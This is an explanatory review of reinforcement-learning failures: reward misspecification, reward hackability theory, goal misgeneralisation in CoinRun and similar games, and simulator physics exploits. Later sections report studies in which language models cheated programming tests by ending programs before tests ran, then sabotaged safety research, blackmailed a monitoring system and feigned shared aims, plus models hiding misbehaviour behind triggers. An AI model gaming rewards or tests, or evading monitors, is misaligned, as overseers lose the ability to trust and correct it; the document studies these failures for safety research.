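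D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. They tested each copy on four types of camera that had supplied training images and on a fifth that had not. Two of the copies gave probabilities of disease that matched the true rates almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but they differed markedly on the fifth, and a clinic using that camera could have received either copy.

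None of these models was an agent. Reinforcement learning probably adds variation, because an agent generates its own training data and a small early difference affects the data it collects next. A reward model can also vary with the seed, since it is a trained network too.

Evidence from more recent work on language models is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several models that were trained further on ordinary data with different seeds. The largest difference between seeds was in a small Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But the extra training made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a reviewer who knew this could have predicted the direction of the change from the configuration alone. As its title indicates, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different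 Jailbreaks* concerns finer differences, in which prompts get past a model's refusals.

Other results show smaller differences. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes, and reports that the runs developed very consistently, apart from some outliers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats five training procedures on three models with three seeds each. The typical spread between seeds in how far the models' answers agreed with a political party ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds became similar again faster late in training, while smaller models never became similar again.

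These results suggest that p is often close to 0 or 1 for broad properties, such as whether a model becomes more harmful overall. It is more likely to be in between for narrow ones, such as whether a model resists a particular jailbreak. Developers can only find out by repeating the training, which many do not do. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes on the assumption that rerunning one would give the same score. When it reran one with new seeds, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that people usually report.

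### Flawed rewards that harm only with stronger agents

A reward can also have a flaw that makes no difference until the agent becomes good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they wrote a "true" reward for the intended objective and one or more flawed substitutes, called proxies. They trained agents with increasingly large networks on the proxies, then scored the agents on the true reward.

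In one traffic task, the agent controls one or more of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward penalises long journeys, and the proxy rewards a high average speed, which seems equivalent. Agents with small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars behind them, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there.

Suppose nine cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all ten. If the waiting car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the other nine travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average is 27. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stays put, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

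| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
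| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

All nine proxies differed from the true reward, and five of them led to lower true reward as the networks grew. A reviewer who flagged every difference would have caught all five but also raised four false alarms. Whether those four were harmless also depended on what else changed. The Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did not lower the true reward in larger networks, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

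These experiments show that a result from one configuration may not carry over to another with the same reward. They do not show identical inputs leading to different results, because network size and training time are both part of the configuration. A developer who trained a small network on the speed reward, saw it merge politely and then scaled it up would have had little warning that its behaviour would change. Comparing the proxy and true rewards on sample drives might not have helped either. In most of the tasks where the researchers measured the correlation between the two rewards, it was strongly positive, but agents still did well on the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

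Static inspection works quite well in the slip-road case because the flaw is in the written reward. A reviewer who thought of parking the car could find the flaw with the arithmetic above, while a trial run with a small network would not reveal it. However, nothing in the formula "average speed" suggests parking the car.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that humans had approved. Three versions of this check each had at least one task on which they rated a bad policy as more likely to be bad than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

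Whether two of the five cases are harmful depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. The large COVID-19 agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counted as worse because the true reward included political cost. The insulin agent reduced patients' health risk but gave them more insulin, which costs money, and many patients would prefer that trade-off.

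### Certifying a proxy requires the true reward

Pan and colleagues could tell a harmful proxy from a harmless one because they had written the true reward themselves. Developers usually have only the proxy. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise whatever path the training takes. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

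J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score on the proxy and worsens it on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Suppose the warehouse robot has only three possible policies, and the proxy gives points only for deliveries that are on time:

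| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: delivers on time | 10 | 10 |
| B: delivers late | 4 | 0 |
| C: stays parked | 0 | 0 |

The proxy scores a late delivery the same as no delivery, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, so the two rewards are unhackable for these three policies. They become hackable if we add a fourth policy that delivers on time on 30 per cent of days and stays parked on the rest. This policy averages 3 on both rewards, so switching to it from policy B raises the proxy from 0 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3.

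Policies in reinforcement learning assign probabilities to actions, so it is normally possible to mix them. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of possible policies includes all small adjustments of some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's average return is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, and added up over all states and actions. Each reward therefore increases in one fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other.

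Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem, but considering only a finite list of policies does. As long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has some useful proxy that is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Finding that proxy still requires knowing the true reward, as the researchers' example of a cleaning robot shows. The proxy gives 1 point for each room the robot cleans. One owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. The proxy is unhackable for this owner because any two clean rooms are worth more than any one, under both the proxy and the owner's values. Another owner has the same values except that the kitchen is worth 3. The proxy is hackable for this owner because it gives 1 point for the kitchen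 and 2 for the attic and bedroom together, although the kitchen alone is worth more to the owner than the other two rooms (3 versus 2.5).

A static check of this proxy receives the same input for both owners, so it gives the same verdict for both and must be wrong for one of them. Fixing the seed would not help in this case, because the check has no information about what the owner wants.

Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. It is a poor warning because it applies to almost every proxy, so a checker that reported it would flag almost every configuration. The results also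 assume a finite number of states and actions.

### What a known angle buys

Developers may know roughly how wrong their proxy is, even if they cannot write down the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 conference paper by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, derives a guarantee from this kind of knowledge. It uses the same geometry, in which each reward is a direction in the space of action frequencies, and measures a proxy's error as the angle θ between its direction and the true reward's. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

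The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training on the proxy starts somewhere inside and first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the region, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. From then on, the policy can only move along the boundary. The proxy still rises, more slowly, but the true reward may start to fall.

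The rule for when to stop follows from adding two angles. Suppose training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward could be another θ away, so it is certain to be rising only while φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. In terms of the proxy, which the developers can measure, training should stop once

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

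If θ is at most 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. At 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate drops to about 17 per cent of the fastest.

The researchers tested this in small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early reduced the reward by 10 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the rule stops training when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, and most of them would have kept rising.

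If developers underestimate θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, their stopping threshold gives no protection in the worst case. Suppose θ is 30 degrees but they believe it is 20. They would keep training as long as the proxy rose at more than 34 per cent of its fastest rate. Moving at 65 degrees to the proxy raises it at 42 per cent of that rate, so training would continue. But that direction could be 95 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true reward would be falling.

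The angle is not in the reward function or configuration. The researchers suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned one. The method also needs to know how often the agent takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate for a large system. The experiments used an exact planning method, whereas real projects train neural networks.

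Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy stops working, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The angle result is a partial exception because a reliable bound on θ gives a safe stopping point, but it is hard to see how anyone would obtain that bound for general-purpose systems. Maier and colleagues add that even a perfect objective would not determine behaviour, because the network is limited, the data are finite and training stops before reaching the best solution.

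### How many bits a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the same gap by asking how much a designer would have to communicate about the true reward to make a proxy safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for the proxy. An average true reward below a chosen threshold counts as a catastrophe. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

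bits ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the true reward that the agent would earn by pursuing an unrelated goal. Dividing by a increases the requirement because the agent may be unable to reach any one safe outcome that the designer identifies, so the proxy has to identify about 1/a of them on average.

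The minimum size of a safe proxy depends heavily on the values assumed. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an unrelated goal is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or around 290 kilobytes, which is no larger than a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues give much larger totals for a coding agent that runs an organisation's software. They suggest that describing one outcome, such as the full record of future requests and logs, might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative.

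The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. This assumption is plainly false for most tasks. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single reward. The researchers argue that the requirement would remain huge, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are equally attainable and that the environment involves no chance. For the warehouse robot, "the right parcels are in the bay, undamaged" is a large group of outcomes that a competent robot can nearly always reach. With a close to 1, the minimum falls to a few bits. The bound is therefore more of a concern for open-ended work than for moving parcels.

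Where its assumptions hold, the bound lets a reviewer reject some reward functions without reading them. A reward function written in 2,000 characters contains at most 16,000 bits at eight bits per character, so it is too short if a safe proxy for the task needs 2.3 million bits. Passing this check does not show that a reward function is safe, because a long one may contain enough information and still be wrong. If the file loads a learned reward model, the reviewer would also have to count the information in the data that trained it.

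Two further assumptions are that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and that the agent optimises it perfectly. Designers can correct a reward as they watch the agent, so they need to specify less at the start. They can also limit how hard the agent optimises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, even a proxy with very little information can improve on an untrained policy. This result fits the traffic agents that behaved well only while their networks were small. Developers also commonly stop training early and then freeze the weights, so the deployed system is not explicitly maximising any reward. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when such a system is safe.

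## Goal misgeneralisation: a correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can learn a wrong goal even when its reward exactly matches the designers' intended objective, as the warehouse robot at the north wall did. This can happen because training adjusts the agent only according to the rewards it actually received.

### Two goals that fit the same record

Shah and colleagues describe a case small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from a record of the ones that a user, Alice, has picked. It scores each flight as

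score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and it searches for values of a, b and c that would have led to the same picks. Alice's own values are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expensive flights and night flights, and dislikes stops most of all. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2.

| List | Flight | Score with Alice's values | Score with the assistant's values |
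|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's pick) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice's pick) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Alice's values and the assistant's both give the highest score to the flight she picked each time, so the assistant's record is perfect. But the assistant's values favour expensive flights and night flights, while Alice's dislike of stops was enough to explain both picks, since each was the only non-stop flight available. Given a new list, the assistant booked the flight Alice would have liked least.

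Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to become competent rather than only memorise a sequence of moves. Another goal must also correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but meeting them doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. The researchers expect agents to favour a wrong goal when it is easier to recognise than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

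### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. The agent starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right.

In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, collecting the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and everything else earns 0. A reviewer checking whether this reward encourages idling, loops or early deaths would find nothing wrong with it, because the agent can earn points only by doing what the designers want.

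The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. After training, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They did so consistently across several random seeds.

How often an agent collects a moved coin is misleading by itself, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a rerun of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was looking for coins. Shah and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed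 the agents' scores.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Other tasks can need more variety in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region there.

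Even in CoinRun, it was unclear at first whether the agent's wrong goal was to run to the right or to reach the wall where the coin used to lie. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change them. Someone who inspected the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would therefore have identified neither the intended goal nor the wrong goal that the agent was following.

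### Short episodes, needless questions and a bad guide

Monster Gridworld, a game in Shah and colleagues' collection, shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when training and testing use the same kind of starting levels. The agent moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

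The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on 100 or 200, then tested all of them on 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting useless shields and ate fewer apples than the others. They had earned points for apples in training and never for shields, so they had the information to tell the two goals apart. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem.

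The same collection includes a case that involves no game or reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then gives the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the sum was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. All ten examples were correct, but they were as consistent with "ask at least one question first" as with the intended task.

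Shah and colleagues designed both of these cases to produce the failure. They found another in an existing system, where an agent must visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a partner that knows the order often visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected that it was repeatedly losing points. The researchers say their examples give little information about how common such failures are in practice.

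### When the revealing levels are rare

In the original CoinRun experiment, no training level separated the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask what happens when a few levels do. Let α be the share of training levels in which the goals come apart, and let Δ be the amount an agent with the wrong goal loses in each of them. It loses nothing in the other levels, so its average shortfall is

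α × Δ

Training never reaches the best possible average exactly. If it stops within ε of that average, and αΔ is below ε, then an agent with the wrong goal is already close enough for training to stop, and training may end with that agent.

With α = 0.01, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the agent performs perfectly in 99 training levels out of 100 and loses a full point in the other. Its average shortfall is 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in 95 per cent of the situations it meets after training, its average shortfall rises to 0.95. To rule this agent out, the developers would need the goals to lead to different behaviour in more than 2 per cent of the training levels. If the agent lost only 0.25 each time, they would need more than 8 per cent.

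Abdel Sadek and colleagues state their theorem for returns between 0 and 1, where Δ can't exceed 1, so they use the simpler condition that α is at most ε. The theorem shows that training can end with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. It is also hard to apply in a review because ε is not in the configuration. Developers choose the number of training steps, but they usually don't know how close those steps will bring the agent to the best possible average.

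### Training where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels differently. They use the agent's regret, which for each level is

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

In minimax regret training, a program called the adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent with the wrong goal has an average regret of only 0.01 on the original mix of levels, but the adversary can train it entirely on levels where the wrong goal and the intended goal require different behaviour, and its regret on those is 1. This gives the agent a strong incentive to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole level and gets within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary, it loses at most ε on any mix of the available levels. With the figures above,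 it could lose at most 0.02 after training, instead of 0.95.

Selecting the levels with the lowest returns would not work as well. Some mazes have no path to the cheese, so every agent scores 0 in them, and an adversary that selects for low scores could fill training with them. An adversary that selects for high regret does not choose these mazes, because their regret is also 0.

The researchers tried this in three small maze games and compared it with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels.

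| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1 per cent |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10 per cent |

The simplest regret method keeps a list of high-regret levels and repeats them, and a more advanced one also makes small random edits to them. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret method learned the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the levels separated the two goals, and some learned it with fewer. The strongest combination succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used a separate program to solve each maze and calculate the exact best return.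 Developers of larger systems rarely have such a program.

An adversary that doesn't know the best possible return on a level has to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has ever had there. In the keys and chests task, these estimates were unreliable because high scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with many keys and few chests. The adversary therefore often chose the wrong levels, and the more advanced regret method did worse than ordinary training.

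None of these methods helps if the adversary can never produce a level that separates the goals. When the share was exactly zero, the agent learned the intended goal only if the random edits could create such levels. The warehouse developers would therefore need a simulator that could put the bay on another wall, and a reward that was still correct in those unusual layouts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward stays correct but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

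### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system in several stages, and a goal from an early stage can survive the later ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching an object such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of those agents on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents.

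They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested every agent on 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

The training rewards did not determine what an agent should do with most of these pairs, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices:

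probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The agent should choose an object over one that scores 1 point lower about 73 per cent of the time. For pairs that the researchers had left out of the calculation, this method correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of cases.

Agents continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the two stages could therefore change an agent's preferences significantly. A reviewer who read only the second stage's reward and configuration could not predict this.

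Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A reviewer therefore can't assume that agents generally favour shape over colour, or the reverse.

Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals in its training. They report that it also predicts well for types of training sequence they had not used to fit it. The model comes close to a static check for wrong goals, since it needs only a new agent's training history. But to build it, they first had to train and test many agents in the same kind of maze, and nobody has a comparable collection of agents for a warehouse robot or a large language model.

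### A change of prompt with the same reward

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated ones. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. These models also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

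The reward in this study was flawed because a model could earn it by fooling the tests, so this is not strictly goal misgeneralisation. MacDiarmid and colleagues also ran the training with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task), which presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy in the study.

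Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Their score for wider misbehaviour averages ten measures, including how often the model uses blackmail to block a monitoring system and how often it frames a colleague for breaking the rules.

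In five training runs with the ordinary prompt, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, the prompts included lines such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also cheated, but their scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

A reviewer comparing the two configurations would see the same reward and a small difference in the prompt. Without knowing these results, many reviewers would probably flag the version that calls cheating acceptable, even though it produced the better-behaved model.

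The researchers also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. The documents had already caused some misbehaviour on the blackmail measure before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained without that measure. Interviewing the model about reward hacking before the final stage of training would have given false reassurance.

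An earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had less clear results. The four openly available models it used learned to cheat in most runs with hints in the prompt, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Jose and Stastny note that this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In the comments on the team's post, a reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack had the highest average rate of misbehaviour. The reply agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. A prompt can do little to reduce misbehaviour that is already rare.

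Inoculation prompting also has practical limits. A separate study by Anthropic found that effective prompts may be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a trigger appears.

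Jose and Stastny's experiments show that the reward alone did not determine how far the misbehaviour spread, but they do not show that a particular sentence in a prompt will make other models safe.

### Looking for the flaw in the training levels

A sceptic could reply that most of these failures are flaws in the training data that someone inspecting the data would find. This is a fair point about CoinRun. Its creators wrote in their description of the game that the coin appears at the far right, so a reader who wondered whether that mattered could have raised the problem before anyone trained an agent. A program could also generate a few thousand levels and list everything that never changes. In the warehouse simulator, that list would include the position of the bay, and moving the bay in some of the layouts would take little work.

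Such an inspection works best when the developers wrote the level generator themselves and can think of most of the plausible wrong goals. Even then, it can't show which goal a particular agent has learned.

A long list of constants makes this harder. In CoinRun, the list would also include the coin's appearance, the wall behind it and the direction of travel. In a realistic simulator, it might have thousands of entries, most of them harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of such constants leads to a wrong goal when they change, which would help reviewers decide how much effort to spend on them.

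A search for constants can also miss a feature that varies too little. If the bay is on another wall in 1 per cent of the layouts, the search does not flag its position, but the robot may still learn to go to the north wall. With ordinary training, agents learned a similarly wrong goal at that rate of variation in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three games.

In Monster Gridworld, short and long episodes start in the same way, so even a perfect inspection of the starting levels would reveal no difference between them. They differ in length, which is set in the configuration. But to see why 25 steps is too short, a reviewer would need to know how quickly a trained agent destroys the monsters, which depends on how good the agent becomes.

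Often there is no level generator. Shah and colleagues describe a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Another program, which looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. The rulers were visible in the photographs, but someone had to suspect that the program might use them.

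Some constant features of training data go unnoticed because they hold everywhere at the time. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before 2020 to arrange a user's social life. Because the user always met her friends in restaurants, the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than whatever she prefers, and keep booking them during a pandemic. A reviewer in 2019 would probably not have listed the absence of a pandemic as a feature of the training data.

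The language models present a similar difficulty. Jose and Stastny think the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour probably comes from the text the model read in its earliest training, which may run to trillions of words. A reviewer could search that text for discussions of reward hacking, but the search would not show how strongly the model had connected reward hacking with other misconduct.

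### Altered levels and repeated training

Running the trained agent on altered levels gives more direct evidence. The tester changes one feature that was constant in training, such as the position of the coin, and watches the agent. If the agent remains competent but goes to the wrong place, the tester has found a wrong goal. If it gets stuck or moves aimlessly, it needs a different fix.

These tests need a comparison and enough episodes. In the CoinRun rerun, the standard agent led the baseline by less than 4 percentage points. To distinguish that lead from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors, the tester would need to run each agent on about 1,500 levels. The permeable wall gave a clearer result with far fewer trials, but even 114 successes out of 114 are compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 2.6 per cent.

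Repeating the training with other seeds shows whether the wrong goal is an accident of one run. In CoinRun the wrong goal appeared consistently across seeds, so testing a single agent would have been enough to find it. Golechha and colleagues saw more variation when they trained models on documents describing the cheats and then applied reinforcement learning. The small model Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials with one seed and 39 per cent with another.

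Testing a few seeds can also miss the problem. If three in ten warehouse robots learn to go to the north wall, the chance that three newly trained robots all learn the right goal is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. With ten robots it falls to about 3 per cent.

A test result also applies only to the features the tester altered. Brown and Young's 276 pairs varied the colour and shape of the objects, so they would not have shown whether an agent had also learned to prefer one corner of the maze.

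## Exploits of simulator physics and software environments

Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, which obeyed its game's physics, some agents get high returns by doing things that real physics would not allow, such as gaining speed from an error in the simulator's arithmetic. This can happen even when the reward function and the learned goal are both correct. A simulated robot rewarded for speed does what its designers asked when it shoots across the floor, even if it can do so only because the simulator models the floor incorrectly.

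### Where a simulator departs from physics

A physics simulator calculates motion in steps, often of a few milliseconds. At each step it works out the forces, updates every speed and position, and checks which objects touch. It can miss whatever should have happened between two steps, which is how the warehouse robot could drive through a thin rack.

Simulators also approximate contact. Simulated objects often overlap slightly at the end of a step, and the program has to push them apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two common physics engines do this. PhysX separates the objects within one step, up to a maximum speed the user can set, while MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes the overlap over several steps. If a can overlaps the side of a basket by 20 millimetres and a step lasts 4 milliseconds, PhysX has to separate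 them at 5 metres per second, which is enough to throw the can out of the basket.

Computers also store numbers in a limited space. A 16-bit counter holds values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0. Programmers write rules for the situations they expect, but the simulator also computes results for the ones they don't expect. If no rule says that a character needs its feet on the ground to push itself forward, it can push itself forward in mid-air.

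Of all this, a configuration usually lists only the step length, and perhaps the maximum separation speed.

### An oscillator that gains energy

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how a time step can create energy. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed, and ω a number that measures how fast it swings. The simplest way to simulate it, the explicit Euler method, takes the current position and speed and assumes they hold for the whole step of length h:

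new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy per kilogram is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula makes the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + ω²h²) × old energy

A real weight on such a spring would keep the same energy. With ω = 10 (about 1.6 swings a second) and h = 0.01 seconds, the simulated weight gains 1 per cent more energy at every step. After 100 steps, or one second, it has about 2.7 times its starting energy. After ten seconds it has about 21,000 times as much, and its top speed is about 145 times higher.

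Suppose an agent is rewarded for its forward speed, and one of its limbs swings like this weight. If the agent can push that limb against the floor or the water, it can turn the extra energy into forward motion. The reward formula contains no error, because its designers do want the agent to go fast.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim in a physics simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, reports that the simulator used a simple Euler method that worked well for ordinary motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated numerical errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

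The formula explains the twitching. Over 100 steps of the same 0.01 seconds, a limb with ω = 1 gains about 1 per cent in energy, but a limb with ω = 30 ends with about 5,500 times its original energy.

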